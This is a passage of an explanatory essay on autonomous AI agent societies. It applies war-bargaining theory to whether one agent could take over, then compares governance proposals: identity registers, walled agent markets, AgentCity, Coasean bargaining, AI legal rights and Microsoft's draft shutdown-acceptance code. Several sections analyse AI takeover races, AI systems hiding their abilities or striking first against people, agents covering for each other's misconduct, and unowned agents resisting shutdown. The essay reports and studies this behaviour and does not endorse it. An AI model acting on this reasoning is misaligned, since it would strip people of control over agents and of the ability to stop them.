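Giving the winner real power also changed the elections. In the six worlds where the winner assigned the tasks, agents made ten promises of work, kept four, and traded votes for work three times. In the six worlds where the winner was a figurehead, they made no such promises or trades. In four further worlds, Zhang and Shang made energy purely symbolic, so that no agent could die from running out. The agents almost stopped giving each other energy, but they still competed for the office that controlled the work, and traded votes for work five times.

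## Would the agents stay independent, or would the strongest take over?

An elected leader that takes too much can lose the next vote, but an open network may have no vote. A strong agent there could take what a weaker one has by breaking into its machines or draining its accounts. A society of free agents lasts only if the strong ones usually choose not to do this. States are in a similar position because no authority stands above them, and political scientists have studied when this leads to war.

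### Why the strong might bargain

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that the lack of a ruler doesn't by itself explain why states fight. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so there should be a peaceful division that both prefer to fighting.

Suppose agents A and B both want a set of computers worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of them with probability 0.7, and each side loses 15 in value from the fight.

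- A expects 0.7 × 100 − 15 = 55 from fighting.
- B expects 0.3 × 100 − 15 = 15 from fighting, so it prefers any split that gives A less than 85.

Any split that gives A between 55 and 85 is therefore better for both agents than fighting. If p is A's chance of winning, and c_A and c_B are the damage a fight would do to each agent as a share of the prize, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive fight leaves more room for a deal.

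The result assumes that the agents know the odds, don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize. The last assumption is the least worrying, because the side that gets an indivisible thing can usually compensate the other. Agents could also share a computer by the hour.

But a peaceful split depends on the balance of power. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.95, B expects 5 − 15 = −10 from a fight and would rather let A have all 100. The strongest agent could therefore take over through a series of peaceful bargains.

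### How bargaining breaks down

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that each side has private information and a motive to lie about it. Suppose A thinks there is an 80% chance that a fight would cost B 15, and a 20% chance that it would cost B only 5. A could demand 75, which B would accept in either case. If A demands 85, B gives in if its cost is 15 and fights if its cost is 5. A expects 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 55 = 79 from this higher demand, which is better than 75, although it leads to a fight one time in five.

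B can't prevent this by announcing that a fight would cost it only 5, because it would say the same if the true figure were 15. States can make such claims more convincing by mobilising troops, but that may itself start a war.

The agents may also disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70% chance, each demands at least 55 of the 100, so no split can satisfy both. Russia and Japan had a similar disagreement before their war of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff gave his side even odds, provided it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about both armies, but it could not explain its plan to the Russians without spoiling it. An agent that finds a flaw in a rival's software has the same difficulty, since the rival would repair the flaw as soon as it saw the proof.

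Private information is a better explanation for why a fight starts than for why it continues, because the two sides learn about each other as they fight. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argued that such explanations account poorly for long conflicts, and gave more weight to Fearon's other reason, that a side may be unable to commit to a deal.

This is a particular danger when power is shifting. Suppose there is a prize of 100 today and another tomorrow, and a fight today would decide both. A's chance of winning today is still 0.7, so it expects 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125 from attacking. But B is growing fast, and by tomorrow A's chance will be only 0.1. Fighting would then leave A worse off than giving in, so B could take all of tomorrow's prize. Even if B gives up all of today's prize, A gets only 100, so it does better to attack now.

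B would like to promise A another 40 tomorrow. A would then get 140 in total and B would get 60, more than the 45 it expects from a fight today. But tomorrow B will have no reason to keep that promise. In this example, peace is possible only if A's chance of winning tomorrow is at least 0.4. A can have reason to fight today even if it doesn't expect B to attack later, because the peace that B could dictate is bad enough.

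A large advantage from striking first can also prevent a peaceful settlement. Suppose agents A and B are dividing resources worth 100, the winner of a fight takes everything, and each side would lose 15 by fighting. If A wins with probability 0.9 when it attacks first and 0.5 when B does, A needs at least 75 to hold back and B needs at least 35. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can't do so here if the first strike destroys its victim, because the victim can't retaliate in the next round.

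The thing in dispute may itself be a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to demand more. Computers are similar, because an agent that gives some up to keep the peace has fewer left for resisting the next demand.

### Copies

Unlike states, AI agents can copy themselves. An agent with enough money and computers can turn one skilled worker into a thousand overnight. If the copies keep the same goal, it doesn't have to bargain with them or pay them to stay loyal, whereas a human conqueror depends on generals who may want the throne. Copying therefore turns wealth into power faster and more reliably than hiring does, and the copies can earn more wealth.

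This favours takeover, but copying also helps weaker agents. An agent with backups in many places can survive an attack and strike back, so a rival gains less by attacking first. Many principals can also run agents on the same model. Their agents would then be equally capable, and the principals would differ mainly in how many copies they could afford.

### Growth

Two philosophers, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, model a race between the first AI system powerful enough to disable its rivals and the second. The first needs some time to prepare an attack. The second appears after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defence. One system takes over if

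attack time < lag + defence time

The table shows two of their examples. The times are averages, which we can read as days. The probabilities allow for some variation around those averages.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Chance that one system takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 0.3% |

In this model, the time the systems take to become powerful does not matter if it is the same for both, because it delays the attack and the defence equally. Having many competitors helps, because the second system then tends to follow the first sooner.

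Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think attacking may be quicker than defending, at least when neither side spends much. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attacker and defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is only one in ten. If the defender spends enough to find nine of the ten, that chance rises to nine in ten. More spending on both sides can therefore favour the defender.

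The model assumes that the leading system attacks as soon as it can. By Fearon's argument, it has a reason to bargain instead, because fighting would use up resources and the weaker system would accept a poor deal. The assumption is more plausible if the leader expects its rival to catch up, because it then faces the same problem A did when B was growing. Fast growth is probably the strongest reason to expect a takeover, because it can give one agent a decisive lead and make the others afraid to wait.

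### Proof of intentions

If agents could read each other's programs, they might avoid both of Fearon's causes of war, which are private information and the inability to commit to a deal. Each agent could see how much the other would lose in a fight and check that the other would keep its promises. This would strongly favour coexistence, but agents that run on language models are hard to check in this way.

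Two agents can end up fighting even if they can make binding commitments and have no private information. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes a case in which each agent may commit to a minimum demand before bargaining, hoping that the other will have to give way. In the example with a prize of 100, A might commit to taking at least 80 while B commits to at least 40. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than fighting, but together they total 120, so the agents fight.

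An agent might even refuse to look at another agent's commitments, so that the other gains nothing by committing first. If both refuse, they can easily commit to incompatible demands. Conditional commitments are safer. For example, an agent could commit to demanding 80 unless the other has made an incompatible commitment, in which case it would accept an even split. The ability to make commitments therefore helps most if agents develop conditional commitments before they start making threats.

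### Merging

Two agents could avoid bargaining by becoming one. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared them to corporations that can either trade or merge. Trade involves haggling and enforcing contracts. A merger avoids some of this, but the new company has to manage people who pursue their own interests. AI systems might merge more easily by building a third system to pursue the goals of both. They could build it somewhere both can inspect, move their resources to it in stages, and then shut themselves down.

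The new system needs a rule for weighing the two goals. A natural choice is to maximise a weighted sum,

0.7 × U_A + 0.3 × U_B

where U_A and U_B measure how well an outcome serves each agent's goal, and the weights match their chances in a fight. But this can go badly for B. If every unit of resources is worth the same to either goal, the sum is highest when A's goal gets all 100 units, because each unit adds 0.7 there and only 0.3 if it goes to B's. If each goal instead values an extra unit less the more it already has, both get a share. With logarithmic values, for instance, the split is 70 to 30. Otherwise B should insist on a guaranteed share before it agrees to merge.

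A merger solves the problem of shifting power, because B no longer exists as a separate agent that could break its promise, but it also ends the independence of both agents. If merging were easy, a peaceful population could shrink to a few agents or even one without any conquest. Today's agents can't merge this way. Those that run on language models have no explicit formula for their goals that anyone could add to another agent's, and their principals would also have to agree. The possibility of merging is a reason to doubt that independence would last in the long run, but it has little bearing on the next few years.

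### A single decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such an agency could prevent any threat to its own existence and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. A world dictatorship, a world democracy or a very powerful AI system would qualify.

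A singleton can contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal state does, and it doesn't need a ruler. Bostrom's broad definition includes a population that has come to share the same basic values, or one that follows a moral code under which agents favour others that follow it. Once enough agents had adopted such a code, the rest would have to adopt it or lose business. For example, a universal boycott of agents without off-switches would be a step towards a singleton.

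Bostrom thinks intelligent life from Earth will more likely than not form a singleton eventually. He points to the growth of human organisation from bands to states and international bodies, and to technologies such as better surveillance. The historical trend is weak evidence, since large empires have also broken up. His stronger argument is that a singleton could solve problems that independent powers can't, such as arms races, so support for one might grow as those problems get worse.

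His main argument against a singleton is that everything would depend on it. A badly run state may lose its people to its neighbours or copy their reforms, but a singleton has no neighbours. It might also last forever, if it could detect every challenge early enough. This is a reason to avoid settling the matter early, since a plural society that fails could still turn into a singleton later, whereas a bad singleton might never allow a plural society to return.

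### Symbiosis or competition

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, disagrees with an AI safety researcher who writes as plex about whether a plural society could hold together without being designed to from the top. plex argues that a more capable agent sees further ahead and can steer towards situations that give it even more influence, and that over many steps, agents that care only about winning would overtake those that also care about something else.

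Suppose two agents start with equal resources and each earn 10% a month on them. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its earnings on looking after people and so grows by 8%. Even if neither attacks the other, the first is twice as large as the second after about three years and nine times as large after ten. A rule that every agent must look after some people might not help much, because plex expects competing agents to spend as little as they can on complying.

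Tang's hope is based on symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into a larger one. Tang would start with AI systems that each serve one community and care only about that community, then connect them through agreements at successively higher levels. This resembles Ostrom's nested groups. Tang also points out that competitors sometimes restrain themselves. For example, countries agreed to phase out Freon, a gas that damages the ozone layer, before the alternatives were ready for large-scale use. plex replies that giving up Freon was a small sacrifice compared with giving up the most powerful AI.

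Symbiogenesis is an awkward model for independence. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria and have survived inside larger cells for over a billion years, but they can no longer live outside them. plex expects people who combine with much stronger AI systems to become similarly irrelevant, or to disappear if the larger systems could compete better without them.

Tang and plex both accept that a community that spends resources on care will lose to a ruthless outsider if nobody can punish the outsider. Both also want a stable arrangement that prevents the worst outcomes but otherwise leaves agents free. Tang thinks communities can build it from the bottom up as they learn to govern today's systems. plex doubts that it would hold once some systems are far more capable than people, unless researchers first find a way to keep a system's values stable as it improves. The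 growth example partly supports plex, because an arrangement that only forbids attacks would not stop the slower-growing agent from becoming irrelevant.

### Boundaries

Agents might agree to leave one another alone even if they never share the same values. Andrew Critch, one of the researchers who compared suspicious and trusting programs, has suggested that very different agents could settle on respecting boundaries. A boundary separates an agent from its surroundings, as a membrane does for a cell or a border does for a country. An AI agent's boundary might enclose its memory, its accounts and the machines it has rented.

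Agents that can't negotiate may still coordinate on an obvious choice, which game theorists call a Schelling point. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) gives the example of players who win a prize if they all name the same number above zero. They tend to name 1. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch applies this idea to ethics by asking how a very diverse population of intelligent beings would answer a moral question if each were trying to match the others. "Stealing is bad" is a plausible answer, since any successful civilisation needs some protection for what its members have built.

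Such a norm may not protect everyone. In a comment on *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, a reader points out that a civilisation might agree that stealing from its own members is bad but stealing from outsiders is good. Similarly, AI agents could respect one another's boundaries but not people's, or agents on one network could exclude those on another from the norm.

Large differences in power are a more serious problem. Two agents of similar strength both save resources if they don't have to guard against each other, but neither saves much if one is too weak to resist anyway. People start and delete AI agents every day without asking whether they have crossed a boundary, and they don't negotiate with grass before they mow it. An agent that much more powerful than the others might treat them the same way.

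The norm of respecting boundaries can still restrain the strongest agent as long as the others are stronger together and expect one another to act. But each of them would rather let the others do the fighting, and the strongest could offer some of them a share of what it takes. The norm is therefore good for maintaining an existing balance of power, but it can't replace one.

### Peace among agents and safety for people

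A society of agents could be stable and still be bad for people. Agents that can read each other's code might cooperate to hide one another's misconduct. Agents might also divide resources peacefully among themselves and leave people very little, much as Borah's kings did with their subjects.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein nevertheless think that several powerful AI systems would probably be safer than one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. People then have a 10% chance of a good outcome if a single system takes over, but if a hundred systems coexist, about ten should share those values. People could also join a coalition, as small countries do, and even a weak ally can decide a contest between two evenly matched sides.

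The argument depends on the systems succeeding or failing independently. If they all come from one developer, or from several that use the same methods, they may share the same fault, and a hundred systems would then offer little more protection than one. The ten friendly systems also have to keep up with the other ninety, which may devote no resources to people. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that people could also become casualties of long wars between AI systems. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer.

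The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that people could live among far more capable machines the way retirees live in a foreign country. They would have few skills to offer, but they would be safe as long as their property was protected by the same law the machines used among themselves, because the machines would then have a reason to keep that law. Dai objected in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* that machines able to merge their goals would not need law to keep the peace among themselves. In that case, the more easily AI systems can cooperate, the less reason they have to maintain institutions that also protect people.

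Dai also saw a conflict between merging and human control. A system that lets people switch it off could hardly merge with one that doesn't, because the combined system either can be switched off or can't. If merging brings a large advantage, systems with off-switches would tend to fall behind.

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to relations between people and AI systems of roughly equal power. He expects bargaining to be unusually difficult because nobody has fought a war against AI systems and people can't easily measure what these systems can do. Some people may also refuse to see a machine as an opponent worth bargaining with. Power is likely to shift quickly towards the AI systems as they improve, which puts people in A's position, with a reason to act before it is too late. AI systems that foresee this have a reason to hide their abilities or to act first.

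A compromise over the off-switch is especially hard because the switch is itself a source of power, like Finland's islands. AI systems that accept one become weaker in every later negotiation, and people who give theirs up can't count on getting it back. Goldstein's model no longer applies when one side is vastly stronger, because that side doesn't need to bargain.

People could also lose their influence without any conflict. A company that lets an agent choose its suppliers may beat one that waits for a manager's approval, which gives competitors a reason to do the same. Each decision to delegate can be sensible and reversible on its own. After enough of these decisions, agents would be dealing mainly with other agents, and the people who still owned the agents might no longer understand the business well enough to take back control.

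## How could people govern agents that no one person controls?

People who no longer understand what their agents are doing can still turn to the law when something goes wrong, but the law works only if someone can be held responsible. Suppose a bakery's agent pays $5,000 in digital money through a blockchain to an agent that sells flour, and the flour never arrives. The selling agent runs on sealed hardware in a rented computer. The bakery wants its money back and wants someone to stop the agent from cheating others.

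### Nobody to blame

Hu and Rong trace responsibility through six technical layers, which from the bottom up are undersea cables, internet protocols, the blockchain, a market in computing power, the sealed hardware and the agent. Whoever runs a layer can plausibly deny responsibility for what happens in the layers above it. A cable company, for example, can argue that it can't read the encrypted traffic it carries, and that a highway authority isn't responsible for where drivers go either.

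| Party | Its excuse | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner who launched the agent** | The agent decided to cheat, and the owner can no longer stop it | Compensate the bakery, if anyone can find the owner |
| **Developer of the model** | It released the model to the public and doesn't control the copies | Train later models not to cheat |
| **Host of the computer** | The sealed hardware hides the program from it | Unplug the machine |
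| **Operators of the blockchain** | Any of them that refused a valid payment would break the shared rules and pay a penalty | Change the rules, if enough of them agree |
| **The agent** | It is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it | Return the money, if it still has it |

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in large organisations "the problem of many hands". But these layers lack the hierarchy that an investigator can follow in an organisation.

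The usual forms of oversight fail too. No single platform can suspend the agent, and an auditor can't look inside the sealed hardware. A regulator can't require a safety assessment before release, because anyone may launch a program without permission. Punishing the person who launched the agent doesn't stop it.

Some of these excuses are weaker than they look. A host that rents a sealed machine to an anonymous customer has chosen not to know what it is hosting, and a law could make it check who its customers are or bear part of the losses they cause. Hu and Rong themselves describe resistance to intervention as a design choice, not a technical necessity. They also point out that agents still depend on people who buy their tokens and sell them computing, and that a blockchain's operators can act together. In 2016, for example, most of the Ethereum network adopted a change that returned money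 a hacker had taken from an investment fund called The DAO.

But collective action of this kind is slow, and an agent can move to another host or country in the meantime. *Self-Sovereign Agent* therefore recommends prevention over punishment. It suggests, among other measures, watching for programs that buy unusual amounts of computing by themselves and making fully automated participation in markets more expensive.

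### A register of agents

The bakery would be better off if its agent had known who was behind the seller before paying. Dean Ball, in Hyperdimensional, proposes giving every agent a permanent, unique identifier, much like an American's Social Security number. The other parties to a transaction could see whom an agent works for, if anyone, and in many cases the law would require this. People would need identifiers too. Ball would still allow anonymous speech, but not anonymous orders for synthetic DNA or anonymous accounts with access to large amounts of computing power.

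Ball's register would also list self-sovereign agents, which have no human owner. Those that obey the law could trade like anyone else, except that by default they could not buy houses or operate machinery such as bulldozers. If an agent committed crimes, it would go on a blacklist, lawful businesses would refuse to deal with it, and the authorities would freeze its assets.

Ball opposes a total ban on self-owned agents because he thinks they will exist even if they are illegal. A ban would shut the harmless ones out of honest work and so push them towards crime. He compares a ban to the War on Drugs, which worsened many of the problems it was supposed to solve.

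A ban that hosts had to enforce might work better than a ban on drugs, at least until capable models can run on cheap machines. People can grow or make drugs in small, hidden places, but a capable agent needs a lot of computing power, much of which comes from large companies that governments can inspect.

His incentive for good behaviour may also be weak. The threat of blacklisting deters an agent only if it earns enough from lawful work to have something to lose, and Ball expects competition to push honest pay down to subsistence while crime pays better.

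An expelled agent could also register a copy of itself under a new name. When agents work for people, a register can limit each person to one identity, but a self-owned agent has no body or birth certificate to check. The register could instead give all agents that run on the same model one shared record. Ball argues that this would give the AI systems that increasingly do AI research a reason to make their successors well behaved, since one agent's crimes could ruin the standing of every agent that shares its record.

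Ball doesn't know who could build such a register. He thinks a scheme led by the US government would probably fail, because the government lacks the competence and Americans distrust federal identity schemes. One reader rejected the claim that self-owned agents are inevitable, arguing that it lets AI companies carry on as if they had no choice. Another observed that people can know who is accountable for a decision without knowing whether it was right.

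### A market with walls

A register doesn't stop honest agents from doing damage together. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading programs are thought to have set off a sudden collapse in share prices. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe markets in which agents trade with one another as a "sandbox economy". Such an economy can arise by accident or by design, and the more permeable its walls, the more easily trouble inside can spread to the human economy. The researchers expect an accidental and highly permeable one unless people act, and no company or government can change this alone.

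One way to separate the agents' market further from the ordinary economy is to give agents their own currency and control its exchange for ordinary money. Tomašev and colleagues also suggest using the currency to make the market fairer. Early studies indicate that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. If every user started with the same amount of agent currency, their agents could bid on equal terms for scarce computing or data. By a standard the paper takes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, the auction would be fair if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover currency to their own. But Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent could still bid better with the same budget.

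A seller in this market would carry signed digital certificates, for example from a marketplace that confirms its past deliveries. A buyer's agent can check the signature on its own and needs to trust only the issuer. Regulators could cancel the certificates of agents that cheat, and might make it illegal to deal with unregistered agents.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) turn these ideas into a plan with four layers of protection: market design, minimum safety standards for each agent, constant monitoring, and outside regulation. They want several layers because any one may fail. Under this plan, the flour seller would have to put down a deposit before taking an important order. If an independent AI overseer found that it had cheated, the deposit would go to the bakery or an insurance pool.

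The market would also have circuit breakers. When trading suddenly speeds up or one group of agents starts to accumulate most of the computing power, software would first slow those agents down or charge them more. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity. The exact triggers would stay secret so that agents couldn't stay just below them. When a group of agents causes harm and nobody can tell which member was at fault, the law could hold the whole group liable, as it does with a company.

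All this protects people only if agents use the market. Safety checks take computing time, so an unchecked agent outside the market can charge less than a checked one inside it. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents will be able to charge more. That seems plausible for medical advice but less so for flour, where the buyer may just want the lowest price.

The plan also brings back much of the central control that a free society of agents is supposed to lack. Whoever runs the central directory and the circuit breakers can stop every agent in the market. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over these controls and use them against everyone else. They call for governors who are "accountable and incorruptible" but don't explain how to get them.

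They also disagree with Ball about self-owned agents. Their market admits an agent only if its identifier leads to a verified legal owner, and the same applies to any agents it creates.

### Agents as lawmakers

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a blockchain economy meant to divide up the power that a central operator would hold. Agents make the laws, software carries them out, and people judge disputes. Every agent has a human owner, who pays if it misbehaves.

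The agents' laws are contracts written as computer programs. Each contract divides a project into tasks and sets the budget, deadline and required quality. A proposal needs five sponsors. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then rank all the alternatives, with one vote per agent. If 60% of agents take part, the proposal that beats the most rivals in head-to-head comparisons wins. Software then checks that the winning proposal fits the constitution and that the final program matches what the agents approved.

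Agents bid for the resulting tasks. By default, a bid's score is

0.6 × reputation × fit + 0.4 × (1 − price / budget)

where reputation and fit, which measures how well the agent's skills match the task, both run from 0 to 1. Suppose the budget is $100 and two agents fit the task perfectly. An established agent with a reputation of 0.9 asks for $90 and scores 0.58. A newcomer starts with a reputation of 0.5, so it has to ask for less than $30 to win. This resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick proposed for newcomers, and it similarly discourages agents from discarding a bad record.

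In AgentCity, software freezes any agent that starts behaving unusually. A panel of at least five people then reviews the evidence. The panel can stop any agent, lift a freeze, fine the owner or amend the constitution, but it can't propose laws or assign work.

The agents decide only what work to do and on what terms. People write the constitution and the voting procedures, and agents can't amend either. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that this is self-government over tasks, not institutions. Clerk agents supplied with the system run the debates and turn decisions into code, and the design assumes they are trustworthy. It has no protection for the other agents if the human panel is corrupt and most of the agents are hostile.

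AgentCity's rule of one vote per agent is also questionable. On Moltbook, the average owner had 88 accounts, and an owner with that many agents in AgentCity would have 88 votes. Each agent must pay a deposit to register, but this limits such owners only if they are short of money. AgentCity looks for blocs that vote alike, but it may miss small groups or groups that coordinate only on important votes.

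Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that if each agent is accountable to its owner, the whole population will act as people want. Loyalty to owners isn't enough for this, because in a social dilemma every agent can serve its owner faithfully and still leave all the owners worse off. The claim therefore depends on how well the fines and the agents' laws change the agents' incentives.

Ruan and Zhang planned to test this with 200 agents, 15% of them hostile, in an economy with a shared pool of resources. They would run four versions, ranging from no rules to the full system, ten times each. Halfway through, they would add 15 more hostile agents, remove 20 of the most reputable ones and declare a finished piece of work defective. They predicted that the full system would complete over 80% of its projects and the version without rules under 40%. The experiments were still in progress in April 2026,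 and Ruan and Zhang don't appear to have published results since. The experiments would not test the human part of the system, because software plays the panel.

A month earlier, Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, proposed a more ambitious version of the same idea. It treats agents as businesses with a legal identity and sends disputes to a "Judicial DAO", an organisation that runs on a blockchain. More than sixty specialised institutions, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of what a society needs, would manage everything from resources to shared values. The evidence is a worked example of an international payment, which illustrates the design but doesn't test it. Ruan admits that more theory is needed to explain why participants would accept such an organisation's rulings. The system also depends on a digital token, NETX, named after the foundation where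 Ruan works, so the foundation may have a financial interest in the system's adoption.

### Bargaining instead of planning

AgentCity's agents pass laws that bind everyone involved. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes that agents settle many conflicts by private agreement instead. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, but wrote this essay in a personal capacity. It builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict themselves if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find one another, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments set general rules, although they know little about what each person wants. Krier argues that agents could do the bargaining at almost no cost.

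In one of Krier's examples, a delivery truck's agent wants to send it down a street where a child has asthma. The residents' agents announce what they would charge for the fumes. Suppose there are ten households and a detour would cost the truck $3. If each household asks for 20 cents, the truck's agent pays $2 and the truck drives through. If each asks for 40 cents, the total is $4, so the truck takes the detour. The residents' agents could drop the charge for a woman in labour on her way to hospital.

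A resident might hold out for an absurd price. Krier suggests that neighbours form a club in which each privately enters the least they would accept, and software makes the other side a single offer at a common price. He thinks members would then have no reason to exaggerate, but this isn't always true. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners, nine of whom would accept $20,000 each, while the tenth would accept no less than $30,000. A common price that satisfies all ten has to be at least $30,000, so the tenth homeowner sets it, and would gain by claiming $35,000 if the developer could afford that. Krier's second safeguard, taxing owners on the value they claim, is stronger, because anyone who valued a house at $10 million to block a project would be taxed on that amount.

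Bargaining also can't decide who has to pay whom. If the residents have a right to clean air, the truck's operator pays them, and if the truck has a right to pass, they pay the operator. Krier leaves such starting rights to existing law and democratic politics. These rights matter more when people are unequal, since a poor farmer who needs cash may sell one cheaply. Krier would give everyone a basic agent or an allowance of computing, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But agents, unlike phones, bargain against each other, and *Virtual Agent Economies* warns that a small difference in skill could matter a great deal between two agents that negotiate thousands of times a day.

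Krier would keep the state but give it a smaller role. Courts must make the trucking company pay if it breaks its agreement, and the law must prohibit what nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to start a pandemic. Krier acknowledges that rulers can't credibly promise not to abuse their power, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. He hopes public records and automated audits would make abuse harder to hide.

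The idea has some official support in Britain. In a programme thesis for the research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) expects AI to sharply reduce the cost of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements, and imagines agents faithfully representing people in all three. A reader of Krier's essay pointed out that making deals easier has a drawback, because the effort they take can be informative. A carefully written job application used to indicate real interest, but AI now lets people send hundreds of them.

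### Rights for agents

Krier's agents bargain for people, who can own things and go to court. Agents generally can't do either because, as Hu and Rong note, the law doesn't recognise them as persons with rights and duties. Some American states have also ruled out AI personhood by statute, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. An agent might get around this by controlling a company, which can own property and sign contracts. Ball's lawful self-owned agents would need an arrangement like this, because a court can't easily enforce a contract with something that isn't a legal person.

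The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that, for people's sake, highly capable AI systems should have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies can. Some of these systems will probably have goals that conflict with ours. Salib and Goldstein argue that without legal rights, people and AI systems face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would prefer peace.

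The rights work by making peace profitable. Suppose an AI expects to gain 60 by attacking people, after allowing for its losses. If it can earn 5 a month through trade, with a 95% chance each month that the trade will continue into the next, it can expect to earn 100 in total, so it does better by keeping the peace. If it can't own anything, people can take its work without paying, and it gains nothing from peace. A law that only protected AI systems from cruelty wouldn't change this, because it wouldn't give them any income that they would lose by attacking.

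But a parliament that grants these rights can also repeal them, and a sufficiently powerful AI can ignore the courts. Peace therefore depends on both sides continuing to gain from trade. That becomes doubtful if machines can do every job better than people, since an AI might then value the land and electricity people use more than anything people can sell. Property also lets an AI buy more computing power and grow stronger, so the rights that make peace attractive could help it win a later conflict.

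Giving agents legal rights could also hurt the bakery. If the agent that sold the flour were a legal person, the bakery could sue it, but the agent might have no money left, and the person who launched it could deny responsibility. Lawsuits against companies already run into this problem. Lawmakers could require agents to carry insurance, as *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes, or keep whoever launched the agent liable as well.

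### The case for an off-switch

The opposite approach is to require that people can always stop an agent. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. According to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, in THE Journal, the draft ranks human control above autonomy, capability and finishing a task. A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

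The main argument for keeping an off-switch is that it works even when nobody understands what has gone wrong. A contract covers only what the parties foresaw, and a blacklist helps only after someone has noticed a crime. Methods for giving a model good values are still unreliable, and a mistake is much less serious if people can stop it. People can also give agents more independence later if the agents prove trustworthy, but they may not be able to take it back from an agent that no longer obeys.

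Agents can form a free society in the sense used here even if each owner keeps an off-switch, because human control doesn't have to be central. Microsoft's code would exclude sovereign agents from such a society, but it wouldn't stop agents with different owners from trading and making rules together. The code would give Microsoft more influence, because one company would be shaping how a great many of those agents behave.

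An off-switch is of little use when the owner is the problem. If the flour seller's owner wanted it to cheat, the owner had no reason to switch it off. The bakery would need someone else, such as a court, to have access to the switch, but each additional person with access might abuse it.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult because it may have handed parts of its work to other agents, which carry on after it stops. The plan in *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore requires a record of all delegated work, along with a safe way to restart after a false alarm. Agents also act faster than people can follow, so the plan gives some automated overseers the power to stop agents. People would depend on those overseers to detect problems, and would need to be able to stop the overseers too.

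### What each proposal would forbid

| Proposal | Who makes the rules | Who enforces them | Who can stop an agent | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity register** | Governments and whoever runs the register | Businesses that refuse blacklisted agents, and authorities that freeze assets | Its owner, or possibly nobody if it owns itself | Trading with no traceable identity |
| **Walled market** | Market designers and regulators | Software and licensed overseers | Overseers and circuit breakers | Agents without a legal owner or an off-switch |
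| **AgentCity** | People write the constitution, and agents write the contracts for tasks | Software | A human panel or an automatic freeze | Agents without a human owner, and constitutional changes by agents |
| **Bargaining** | The state sets basic rights, and agents negotiate the rest | Courts, deposits and reputation | Krier doesn't specify | Crimes, and deals that risk catastrophe |
| **Economic rights** | Legislatures | Courts | Not settled by the rights themselves | Taking an AI's property or breaking a contract with it |
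| **Microsoft's draft code** | The developer | The developer, through training | Authorised people | Resisting shutdown, or breaking rules to finish a task |

Several of these proposals could work together. The bakery's agent could check the seller in a register, bargain over the price, and leave the money with a third party until the flour arrived, while both owners kept an off-switch. The proposals conflict mainly over agents that nobody owns. AgentCity and the walled market would exclude them, and Microsoft's code would prevent its models from resisting shutdown, which unowned agents might do. Ball would admit unowned agents that obey the law, and economic rights would give them something to lose.

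Excluding an agent from a market doesn't stop it from running. If an unregistered agent offers flour at half price, some bakeries will be tempted to buy from it, and their money will pay for its computing. That is the reason to make such deals illegal, but the law would also have to reach the agent's hosts, which may be abroad. *Distributional AGI Safety* calls for international agreements that leave misbehaving agents no safe haven. Such agreements would be hard to maintain, because a country that rented computers to unregistered agents would collect the fees while most of the victims lived elsewhere.
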